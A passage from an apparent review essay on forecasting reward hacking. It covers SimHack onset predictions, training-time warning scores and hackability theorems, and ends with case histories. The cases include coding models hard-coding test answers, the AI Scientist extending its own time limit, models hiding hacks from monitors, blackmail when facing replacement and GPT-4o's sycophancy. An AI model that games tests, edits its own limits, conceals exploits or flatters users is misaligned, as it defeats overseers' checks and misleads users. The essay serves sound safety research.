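Deng and colleagues collected 325 real training runs, containing more than 19 million attempts, on coding problems with one of two loopholes. In the first, the prompt mentions a testing function without showing it, so the model can write its own version that passes anything. In the second, the grader accepts code that passes the examples printed in the problem, so the model can store those answers. The runs used 33 combinations of settings ("recipes") and took about 9,000 GPU-hours.

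In the main test, SimHack learned from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes. The recipes differed in problem order, number of attempts per problem and learning rate. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. Its ranking of the recipes from earliest to latest onset had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual ranking, where 1 would be perfect.

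For comparison, the researchers ran each recipe five times and used those runs to predict the median of five more. The average error was 23.5% and the rank correlation was 0.67. Five real training runs thus predicted the median less accurately than 100 simulations did, presumably because five runs are too few to average out chance variation.

The average error makes SimHack look slightly more accurate than it is. For the recipe with a low learning rate, both methods had zero error, most likely because hacking never reached the threshold and the researchers recorded the final step as the onset for every run. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%. A cautious designer would also care more about an unusually early onset than a typical one. When Deng and colleagues scored predictions of the step by which a fifth of runs would reach onset, SimHack was barely better than the five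 real runs.

SimHack can still save a lot of computing. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours and one run of the larger model took about 49, so avoiding three of the larger runs saves more computing than the reference runs use. The designer must also sample the larger model before training to set the starting probabilities. For the first loophole, Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 attempts at each of 992 problems, or about a million in all.

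The researchers used the simulator to choose between orders for the same problems. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with the four orders chosen this way than with four standard ones. Putting easy problems first, a common choice, led to early hacking, perhaps because the hard problems came together at the end, where few correct answers competed with the hacks. Allowing more attempts per problem also made hacking begin earlier, since the model had more chances to find a rare hack.

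### Does a rare exploit mean a late onset?

Prime Intellect's planted words suggest that starting frequency matters, while Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher initial hacking rate could take much longer to reach onset. These results can be reconciled because the experiments varied different things. In the forest stories, the researchers changed only the word, and starting frequencies ranged from 0.16% to 84%. Over a 500-fold range with everything else fixed, it would be surprising if frequency had no effect. Deng and colleagues compared policies that also differed in other ways, and they showed that a single starting policy can have very different onsets under different training recipes.

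Prime Intellect's own results are consistent with this. With the same model and the same reward for the word "silver", the word took over after 38 steps under one version of the task score and after 77 under another. SimHack requires the initial rates as its starting state. The initial rate is therefore necessary for a good forecast but not sufficient. A designer can reasonably use it to compare exploits within one planned run, as Lyu and colleagues did when they multiplied it by the grader's acceptance rate. To compare different runs, she also needs to know how often honest attempts will succeed, how many attempts the model gets and in what order it sees the problems.

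### Warnings during training

If a forecast turns out to be wrong, the designer may still get a warning before hacking becomes common. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tested whether a model learns to understand its grader before exploiting it. They trained coding models against an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes, and studied a 14-billion-parameter model most closely.

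At regular intervals, the researchers paused to show the model a fixed set of programs that passed the flawed tests without solving the problem. They asked it whether each program was correct, whether the grader would accept it and how it got past the tests. Two other language models scored the replies from 0 to 5. The warning score was the share of programs for which all three replies scored at least 4.

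The model became able to judge correctness at around step 27, to predict the grader's verdict at around step 47 and to explain the exploit at around step 103. Sustained hacking, meaning a rate of at least 25% at two checks in a row, began at around step 164. The combined score passed 0.35 about 40 steps earlier. Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, so a designer couldn't assume it would give 40 steps' notice elsewhere.

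The warning score and the hacking rate both rise during training, so the score could appear to predict hacking merely because both increase over time. To check this, Beigi and colleagues compared 200 earlier checkpoints with similar current hacking rates. Those with higher warning scores hacked more 20 steps later. Checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high warning score later reached 37%, while those that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had a low score reached 25%.

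They also tried replacing the flawed tests with complete ones partway through. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but the warning score hardly changed. When they brought back the flawed tests 80 steps after the switch, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A forecast of how long a reward will last therefore depends on what the model has already trained on. Even if fixing a grader stops the hacking, a later flawed grader may fail sooner than the first did.

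### Exploits that nobody is counting

The 2026 forecasts all concern exploits that researchers could already recognise. Prime Intellect chose the words it counted, and EleutherAI built a separate flawed grader for each kind of exploit. Beigi and colleagues showed their model examples of hacks they had already identified. SimHack sorts every attempt into three categories, so an unfamiliar exploit that also passed the researchers' full set of tests would count as a correct answer, and the simulation would predict a long and successful run.

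A designer can draw the curves from Gao and colleagues without naming an exploit, because any kind of harm lowers the gold score. But the designer needs a trustworthy measure of true quality for at least a sample of answers, and Gao and colleagues point out that even human labels can differ from what people really want. The curves also don't show what the bad answers will look like.

Suppose the household robot's designer has watched a few short training runs in which the robot sometimes tips over the toy bin. With enough records, she might predict that bin-tipping will take over around step 10,000 and plan to stop training at step 5,000. Stopping then would also protect her from any unknown exploit that takes longer than that to learn. But if the robot can learn to drop books into the bin by step 3,000, she would stop too late even if her forecast about bin-tipping were accurate.

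## What does theory say cannot be known in advance?

An exploit that nobody counted can ruin even an accurate forecast of onset, so the designer might look for a proxy with no exploits. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved that if the system can choose any policy, only two kinds of proxy qualify: one that ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, and one that gives the same reward whatever the system does.

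### Two rewards that disagree

Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if there are two available policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average returns under the two rewards. In other words, switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

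Suppose the household robot has only three policies. One proxy gives a point for each item that drops into the bin. Another gives ten points, only once, when all ten toys are in the bin together.

| Policy | True return | Point per item | Single payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the toys away | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tip the bin and refill it | 2 | 50 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The point-per-item reward is hackable because it ranks tipping the bin above tidying. The single reward never reverses the true order, so it is unhackable. Because it allows a tie, the robot might still tip the bin, but it can't raise its score by doing so.

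The same proxy becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. If the robot tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to put the toys away or do nothing, it averages 5 under both the true reward and the single payment. Tipping the bin earns 2 under the true reward but 10 under the single payment, so the proxy ranks it above the coin toss even though it is worse.

Lowering the proxy's reward for tipping only narrows the gap. Suppose the proxy gives tipping 3 points, when its true value is 2. A robot that tidies on a quarter of mornings averages 2.5 under both rewards, which is more than the true value of tipping but less than the proxy's. Some frequency of tidying gives an average between the two values whenever the proxy gives tipping anything other than 2, and at 2 the proxy is the true reward.

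This is roughly the proof that Skalse and colleagues give for systems that can randomise once and stick with the result. Policies in reinforcement learning usually randomise at every step, which can lead to quite different behaviour. For example, a robot in a hallway that tosses a coin once walks to one end, while one that tosses at every step wanders back and forth. Skalse and colleagues prove the theorem for these policies too. It also holds if the designer considers only policies with nearly the best proxy return, or only those that almost always take the same action in a given state.

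The results are more hopeful when the list of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward, and any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. But knowing that such a proxy exists doesn't help a designer much in writing one.

In their example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, since it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Ignoring differences between rooms can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, giving 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable because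 it ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone. The designer needs to know roughly what the details are worth to know which ones she can safely leave out, but often she is using a proxy because she can't specify those values.

### Why hackable rewards often do no harm

The definition counts every reversal, including those that are small, that training is unlikely to find, or that nobody would worry about. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, but if it could, that behaviour would score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, so the pair would be hackable. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The harmless proxies in Pan and colleagues' experiments support this.

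The theorem is therefore of little use for predicting failure. It gives nearly the same result for every imperfect reward, so a designer can't use it to tell a dangerous proxy from a harmless one. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work should weight each reversal by the chance that training would encounter it. The exposure measure from Lyu and colleagues does something like this for a short list of known exploits.

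The theorem does rule out a certificate of safety based on the proxy alone. To guarantee that a higher proxy score will never mean a worse result, a designer must limit the policies or the optimisation, for example by stopping early. Such a guarantee can be narrow. Under the assumptions of a theorem by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, their repaired proxy is unhackable on a set of just two policies: the best policy under that proxy and the reference policy. This is still useful, because the repaired proxy won't favour its best policy over the reference policy if the reference policy is truly better.

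The theorem also gives reason to doubt that a reward is safe just because its task is narrow. If the designer also cares about her books, her sleep and her neighbours, a reward for tidying is an imperfect proxy for everything she cares about. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before anyone relies on it.

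### Things the reward leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reach a more specific conclusion by assuming more. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The proxy includes only some of them, and the robot keeps improving the proxy for as long as it can.

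Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Limited attention and screen space mean that the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and quality. With starting values chosen for illustration, the total changes like this:

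| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

Early optimisation helps because revenue and quality start out scarce. Later it does harm, even though the proxy keeps rising, because the robot gives up a lot of diversity and well-being for a little more revenue and quality, which are no longer scarce.

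In this example the damage stops at 14.1, because pushing diversity or well-being below zero would free no more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the true value will eventually fall below any given level if two further conditions hold. The first is that trade-offs get steadily worse, so that no attribute can rise for ever without the world becoming impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Suppose that revenue of A reduces well-being by A². Revenue of 10 then reduces it by 100, and revenue of 100 reduces it by 10,000, so the total has no lower limit if well-being has none.

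Many omissions don't meet these conditions. A robot that neglects the dusting will leave dusty shelves, but there is a limit to how dusty they can get. An omitted attribute that doesn't compete with the proxy for anything may not decline at all. The theorem also assumes an optimiser that pushes the proxy to its limit, which real training often doesn't do, and it doesn't specify when the harm will occur.

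When the conditions do hold, though, the result lets the designer predict the kind of failure without knowing how the system will behave. If she knows she left well-being out of the proxy, she can predict that it will suffer even if she has no idea what the system will recommend. For an attribute she has never thought of, she can conclude only that something she cares about will be lost.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. If the robot can hold every unmentioned attribute constant, a suitable proxy rises only when the true value does. The person can also keep updating the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement for a while, provided that the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast she reacts and never destroys resources for nothing. If it might destroy resources for nothing, the safest policy in the worst case is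 to switch it off immediately. Neither remedy requires her to predict what the robot will do, but holding every unmentioned attribute constant would be difficult when she can't list them.

### A low test error and a bad policy

A designer who learns a reward model from human judgements will normally test it on judgements held out from training. Even an extremely good result on this test doesn't guarantee that a policy trained on the reward model will have low *regret*, meaning that it gives up little true return compared with the best policy available.

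Suppose a language model usually gives ordinary answers, which deserve a score of 1, but one answer in 1,000 is confident nonsense, which deserves 0. The reward model scores every ordinary answer correctly but gives the nonsense 2. It therefore scores 99.9% of test answers correctly, with an average error of only 0.002. But the policy that maximises its score produces only nonsense, so the regret is as large as it could be. If the nonsense had appeared once in a million answers, the average error would have been a thousand times smaller, but the final policy would have been just as bad.

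The test and the policy disagree because they involve different answers. Test answers come from the starting model, while optimisation shifts the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the mathematical form of this shift when training includes a KL penalty. If the penalty has strength β, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by

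exp(score / β)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the example, the nonsense scores one point more than an ordinary answer. With β = 1, its share rises from 0.1% to about 0.3%. With β = 0.2 it reaches 13%, and with β = 0.1 it reaches 96%. The reward model and its test result are the same in all three cases.

A low average error on test data can limit how badly a reward model misjudges any kind of answer, if the data include enough of each kind. If the average error is e and each kind makes up at least a fraction f of the data, the average error on any one kind is at most e/f. This bound might be good enough in a small gridworld, but some of a language model's possible answers are so rare that e/f is enormous even when e is very low.

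In experiments with language models, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) distinguished accuracy on other models' answers from accuracy on answers from the model being trained. Reward models that were accurate only on other models' answers were poor teachers and tended to cause reward hacking.

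A reward model can't be tested on the trained policy's answers before training, because those answers don't exist yet, though best-of-n sampling gives a preview of some of them. The reward model can also be corrected as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this by retraining it periodically, giving more weight to the old judgements that are most relevant to the policy's current behaviour. This worked significantly better than the baseline methods on summarisation and chatbot tasks. It reduces the problem during training but doesn't give the designer a forecast beforehand.

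### Predicting the win but not the moves

The limits so far would apply to any optimiser, skilled or not. A different argument is that skill itself makes a system hard to predict.

An author can't work out what a much cleverer character would do. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge recalled trying to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, which the editor John Campbell rejected with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the same point with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers didn't play as well, so they couldn't always predict its moves.

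They did know it would try to win, and could be fairly confident it would beat most people. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can predict the destination without being able to predict any of the turns, because she knows where the friend wants to go and trusts him to find the way.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to show that you can predict who will win a game without being able to predict the moves. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to every legal option. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your predictions for the next move are the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one from Deep Blue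 probably has an advantage you missed.

The household robot's designer can be confident that a well-trained robot will score highly on the proxy reward, even if she can't predict how. If she could always identify the highest-scoring policy herself, she wouldn't need to train the robot. When a strong optimiser does something that looks pointless, she should suspect that it earns more reward than the behaviour she expected. That would be good news if the reward were perfect, but with a proxy it is a reason to investigate.

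Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents unpredictability as a formal impossibility result. The chess argument alone supports a narrower claim. According to Arbital, the argument fails in domains simple enough for people to know perfect play, such as noughts and crosses, and it concerns prediction without a machine's help. Deep Blue's programmers could have learned its next move by running the program. Similarly, a designer can train a system in a sandbox and watch what it does, though this may be expensive.

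The argument also concerns exact moves, and an exploit is much less specific than a move. Predicting that the boat in CoastRunners would circle for targets didn't require predicting how it would steer. The exact behaviour in the third of the four predictions is therefore less specific than a chess move but more specific than the result of the game, and it can sometimes be predicted even when the system is more skilled than the person predicting. A weak chess player can't foresee a grandmaster's whole game but can often see that the grandmaster is about to take her queen.

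Some comments on *Belief in Intelligence* question whether intelligence has much to do with reaching a predictable result by unpredictable steps. One reader points out that a thermostat does this equally well. You know the room will stay at 20°C, but you can't say when the heating will come on, because you don't know the weather. The thermostat's steps are hard to predict because you don't know enough about its surroundings, and the same seems true of Murphy's Tetris program, which played terribly.

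### Why the maximum tends to be strange

Yudkowsky and others have used this way of thinking to predict what form failures will take. An *unforeseen maximum* is a higher-scoring policy that the designer never considered. Yudkowsky suggests that people miss these policies partly because, when they look for ways to meet a goal, they look for ones they would like. For example, when asked how an AI might produce smiles, they think of ways to make people happy.

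*Edge instantiation* is the further claim that the unforeseen policy will usually be extreme. Arbital's article of that name credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the explanation that maximising some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values. Suppose an AI has a fixed amount of material and is rewarded for the number of smiling faces it makes. Halving the width of each face lets it make eight times as many, so the reward is highest when the faces are as small as physics allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem makes Russell's explanation precise for attributes that compete.

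Capping the reward doesn't necessarily help. For example, an AI that gets 1 if a cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise might be 99.9% sure of success after pouring in four buckets. It could become 99.99% sure by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron, which would increase its expected reward.

Extreme solutions aren't always bad. The Future of Life Institute published a discussion of AlphaGo, the program that beat a top professional at the board game Go. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, and often didn't build the visible lead in territory that human players expect from a strong opponent. Its play looked odd, but winning was the actual objective, so nothing had gone wrong. Edge instantiation is therefore a reason for a designer to expect strange behaviour, but she needs a separate reason to expect harm.

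If the designer penalises the best-scoring behaviour, the system will tend to move to the *nearest unblocked strategy*, a similar behaviour that the penalty doesn't cover. In Arbital's article of that name, an AI that maximises human happiness plans to give people heroin. Its programmers forbid that, so it turns to cocaine. They forbid a list of drugs, so it tries to invent one that isn't listed. Later it considers paying people to administer heroin, and then running an advertising campaign. The household robot's move from the tipped bin to the bookcase follows the same pattern.

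Arbital gives three conditions under which a designer has to keep patching a system. The system must be searching for anything that achieves its goal, the domain must be too complicated for anyone to list all the neighbouring options, and the designer must be unable to define exactly what she wants. A chess program meets the first two conditions but not the third. The rules define a win, so nobody has to keep patching the program to stop it from winning in the wrong way.

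Wang and colleagues' patched benchmarks give this idea some support, because a new search still found exploits in them, though repeated repairs left fewer in the better-designed ones. Lyu and colleagues' forecasts of replacement exploits were mostly correct, but they used no measure of how similar each exploit was to the blocked one, so "nearest" may be the least reliable part of the name.

### Should designers work on problems they can't yet observe?

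Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties* argues that people should reason about how AI systems could fail before the failures appear. Some systems may behave well until they reach a certain level of ability, then behave badly. Before then, a system may not have formed any bad plan, so even a perfect view of its reasoning would not reveal one. If even one such failure is real and fatal, someone has to anticipate it, because it would be too late to act once it appeared.

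The argument is valid, but it doesn't identify which of the many imaginable problems are real. The essay is only a sketch, with its examples left blank. One commenter complains that people often haven't modelled the alleged difficulties explicitly. He says a clear description of the abilities at which a system would start to fail would show that the problem matters and help define it.

A commenter called Paul raises a different objection on the page about unblocked strategies. He largely agrees that "maximise X, but not by doing Y" is hopeless, but thinks sensible people therefore won't build such systems. On this view, the argument is a good reason to reject one type of design but doesn't reliably predict what will happen. The reply is that advanced systems will probably end up maximising something over a wide range of options, whatever their designers intended. The disagreement is mainly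 about what people will build, which none of the theorems above can settle.

### Simple exploits and short menus

Many of the recorded exploits were simple behaviours found by weak systems. A boat went round in circles, a bicycle did the same, and a program pressed Start. A person could have understood each of these in a minute. Much of the theory is about a powerful optimiser that finds something no person would have thought of, but superior skill doesn't explain why nobody predicted these exploits.

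Skalse and colleagues mention a stranger case from 2002, in which an evolutionary search was supposed to design an oscillator but instead produced a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. This would have been hard to predict because it depended on what else was in the room, not because the search was intelligent.

If this objection is right and most exploits are simple, then calculation, sampling and automated audits should catch a good share of them, and no theorem rules this out. The objection is less reassuring about stronger systems, because the recorded exploits come from the optimisers people had and include only those people understood well enough to record. Skalse and colleagues describe a simulated running robot whose training improved so much that it began to do cartwheels and went fast enough to break the simulator, which nothing in a weaker runner's behaviour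 would have suggested.

A designer can also avoid much of the prediction problem by restricting what the system may do. Suppose she gives the household robot a menu of 20 cleaning routines and watches each one in her living room. If she would be content with any of them, she doesn't need to predict which one will score highest on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice requires limiting the policies or the optimisation. Yudkowsky prefers a list of approved strategies to a vast space of strategies with a few bad ones removed.

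The menu has to describe the routines at the right level. "Put items in the bin" sounds harmless, but it would throw away books if they were among the items. She also tested the routines in only one room, and a routine that is safe there may not be safe in a house with a staircase. A larger drawback is that a restricted system can't do better than the best routine on its menu. That matters little for tidying, because people already know how to do it. But a chess program limited to moves its programmers had already approved would probably never have beaten Kasparov.

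## How have past predictions of failure turned out?

A designer who can't limit her system to a few options has to predict how it will fail, so it helps to know how accurate past predictions were. In one of the best-known sets, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described six ways reward hacking could arise, mostly using the example of an office-cleaning robot. They expected the problem to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. There have been enough failures since then to check these predictions.

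### Six warnings from 2016

The table pairs each source of hacking with a later case from the 26 accounts that Dharna and colleagues collected.

| Source of hacking | Example or reason given in 2016 | Later case |
|---|---|---|
| Partially observed goals | A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess closes its eyes | A NetHack agent made itself hallucinate its goal (2024) |
| Complicated systems | More complex programs have more bugs to exploit | Agents playing hide-and-seek "surfed" on boxes, thanks to a quirk in the physics simulator (2020) |
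| Abstract rewards | Unusual inputs fool a neural network that judges the results | A search for prompts that make a chatbot give unsafe answers found prompts that fooled the safety judge (2024) |
| Goodhart's law | A robot whose reward depends on how much bleach it uses pours bleach down the drain | NetHack agents killed easy monsters for points (2021) |
| Feedback loops | Popular adverts get larger type, which makes them more popular | No clear case |
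| Environmental embedding | A program that plays a board game tampers with the sensor that counts its score | FunSearch, which looks for mathematical discoveries by writing programs, altered the stored answer that its output had to match |

Five matches out of six is weak evidence of foresight, because the categories are so broad that matches were almost certain. Goodhart's law covers almost any proxy that goes wrong, and Amodei and colleagues describe feedback loops as a special case of it. Part of the list also described problems that were already known. They took the feedback loop from existing work on ad placement and cited the circuit that had picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

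The individual examples are better evidence, because they could more easily have been wrong. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described a robot that covers a mess with something it can't see through. A year later, the robotic claw did something similar by placing itself between the camera and the object. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked on both the paper and the claw, so knowing the kind of failure apparently didn't tell them which behaviour to expect.

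Amodei and colleagues also suggested experiments with a "delusion box", which lets an agent distort its own perceptions to make it appear to be earning high reward. They thought the most valuable version would be an environment where something like this was a natural part of the world. NetHack was already such an environment. In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon. It succeeded in 40% of attempts, but they found that it never left the first level. Instead, it hunted for a yellow mould, killed it and ate it, which made it hallucinate. A hallucinating player sees every monster change into a random other one at each step. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the reward function counted this as reaching the Oracle.

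The 2016 paper had described this kind of failure, but predicting the mould exploit from it would have required knowing NetHack very well. Earlier agents in the same environment hadn't found the exploit either. The researchers speculated that their agent explored more deeply because its reward used a language model's assessments of progress. This fits the prediction that hacking would become more common as agents improved, though it is only one case.

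Other predictions have less support. Amodei and colleagues worried that a system whose reward depends on a person would have a reason to coerce or harm that person. None of the 26 accounts describes this. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which applies ideas from criminology to reward hacking, cites an experiment in which language models resorted to blackmail. However, they did so when facing replacement in a simulated workplace, not to earn reward.

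Amodei and colleagues also wrote that an agent that finds an easy hack "won't be inclined to stop". Dharna and colleagues describe a partial exception from Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools. An agent could click on an item in the recipe book and close the inventory at the right moment, and the item would appear without being crafted. The item was useless, but the reward function counted it. One agent kept using this trick and never learned to make even a wooden pickaxe. Another agent, first trained on the opening minutes of human games, where players craft these items properly, avoided the trick. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that can reach more valuable items will abandon the trick, because a fake crafting table can't produce them. If so, the 2016 claim holds only while the agent can't earn more reward without the hack.

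### Making work in StarCraft, camping in NetHack

Amodei and colleagues warned that a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes might create messes to clean. In 2019, StarCraft agents rewarded for dealing damage did roughly this by letting enemy shields regrow, which gave them more damage to deal.

Someone could have predicted much of this. The 1999 theorem on reward shaping had been in print for twenty years, and it gives reason to suspect any bonus for progress that the designer doesn't take back when the progress is undone. To predict the exact behaviour from the theorem, a forecaster needed to know only that one of the game's races has shields that regenerate. But Dharna and colleagues don't mention anyone making this forecast, so the case shows only that it was possible.

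The same project produced a failure that was much harder to predict. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls that the rewards were rising and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the team watched them, it found that they had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over the units and fought quite competently. The researchers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary. The entry on complicated systems in the 2016 list covers this case only as a warning to designers to expect bugs.

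It isn't clear which failure came first. Dharna and colleagues say the runaway agents appeared after the researchers had patched the shield exploit. Foerster's own account places them in the first experiments "without reward shaping", which suggests that these agents never had the bonus for damage. If so, their strategy didn't replace the shield exploit, and the story is weaker evidence than it seems that a blocked system moves to a neighbouring strategy. It does suggest that dropping a faulty bonus isn't enough, since the remaining reward was for winning and the fault lay in the software around the game.

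The camping in the 2021 NetHack competition was easier to predict. CoastRunners had already shown what can happen when a game's score rewards something other than finishing. A forecaster who knew that case could have predicted that the NetHack score would fail and that agents would collect points without making progress. The forecaster could also reasonably have guessed that agents would stay where the monsters were easy.

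Almost nothing wins NetHack, so predicting that agents trained on the score wouldn't win would have been worth very little. A real test would compare how far agents get when trained on the score with how far they get when trained on something else, such as depth reached. Dharna and colleagues don't report such a comparison, so even in this case, where the failure looks obvious, it is hard to say how much worse the score was than the alternatives.

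### The update that flattered people

Amodei and colleagues also warned about relying on quick measures of approval. The designer of their office-cleaning robot would like to know how happy a user would be after examining its work for a few hours. Nobody has time for that during training, so the designer may settle for whether the user seems happy on seeing the office. They expected such shortcuts to make reward hacking worse. A thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer is very close to what they described, although their example was a cleaning robot and they didn't mention flattery.

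On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A shorter explanation a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which can miss problems that a longer evaluation would reveal.

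| Check before release | What it found |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Safety tests | Focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on use by OpenAI's experts | Some felt that the model was slightly off |
| A test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

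Someone could have spotted a weakness in the user trial from its design alone. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had just added to the reward. A model that had learned to collect approval would therefore do well in both training and the trial, so the trial could miss the problem.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" beforehand, and the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages it. But OpenAI doesn't report that anyone predicted this particular update would cause sycophancy, and its process didn't yet include the tests that might have led to such a prediction.

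The experts who felt that something was off came closest to predicting the failure, and OpenAI now says it should have listened to them. It is probably right, but it is hard to know how strong a warning their unease was. They were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have similar feelings about updates that turn out well. If they dislike the tone of every new version, their objection to this one carried little information. OpenAI also wrote its account a week after the release, when hindsight bias could have made the vague warnings seem clearer than they had been.

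OpenAI has since promised to let such judgements block a release, even when user trials look good. This policy will presumably stop some bad updates but also delay some good ones.

### Passing tests without solving the problem

Coding models have learned to pass tests without doing the task, even though tests seem harder to game than human judgment. The 2016 paper was broadly right here too. Its section on reward hacking opens with an agent that finds a bug in its reward function's code, and it recommends careful engineering but acknowledges that this won't catch every bug.

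More specific warnings appeared in 2024, and by the end of that year it was easy to predict that models would target the checks on their code. The AI Scientist, a system built to carry out machine-learning research from start to finish, had two hours to run each experiment. When one experiment ran over, it edited the code to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the experiment faster. In another project from that year, one language model wrote programming puzzles and a second labelled the skills that each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that exaggerated the skills involved in simple scripts, and the second copied its labels from those comments.

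Deng and colleagues cite Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025), among others, as showing that, during training, coding models manipulate the evaluation or exploit the software that runs the tests. Deng and colleagues' own training runs include a clear example. One problem asks for the number of ways to colour a grid and gives a few sample answers. A model's solution returned 3 for a one-by-one grid, 6 for a one-by-two grid, 580,986 for a five-by-five grid and 0 for everything else.

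In these runs, ordinary mistakes were at first fairly common among answers that passed only the printed examples, and obvious hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. A forecaster who expected the early pattern to continue would have predicted the wrong behaviour. A possible reason is that hard-coding works on any problem that prints its examples, whereas a mistake that happens to pass on one problem doesn't help on the next.

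Amodei and colleagues were also right to be cautious about one of their own remedies. They proposed trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that reveal when an agent is willing to cheat, but warned that a capable agent might notice them and do something less obvious. Deng and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues for a related problem, which is that models may learn to hide their hacks if training penalises the ones a monitor catches. In this case training directly rewards the concealment, but a designer who heeded the earlier warning would still have been prepared for it.

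The six sources listed by Amodei and colleagues in 2016 don't cover the possibility that a model that hacks its reward in training may go on to take harmful actions once people are using it. Deng and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, for this possibility. Amodei and colleagues treated a hack mainly as a problem for the task at hand, so a designer working from their list would have looked for damage to the office and might not have asked what else the robot was learning.

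The prediction that hacking would become more common is the hardest to check. Amodei and colleagues thought that designers of the simple systems of 2016 could often fix these problems during development without much harm, but that this might change. Deng and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 paper *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* as evidence that training can find a rare hack and quickly amplify it. They also say Anthropic reported in August 2026 that hacks and loopholes had begun to outpace its ability to filter or fix them. That report fits the 2016 prediction, but the prediction had no date, so a delay could not have counted against it. Deng and colleagues also give no figures from Anthropic's report, and loopholes could outpace repairs either because each environment has more of them or because companies now train on far more environments.

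### An interest in the scorer

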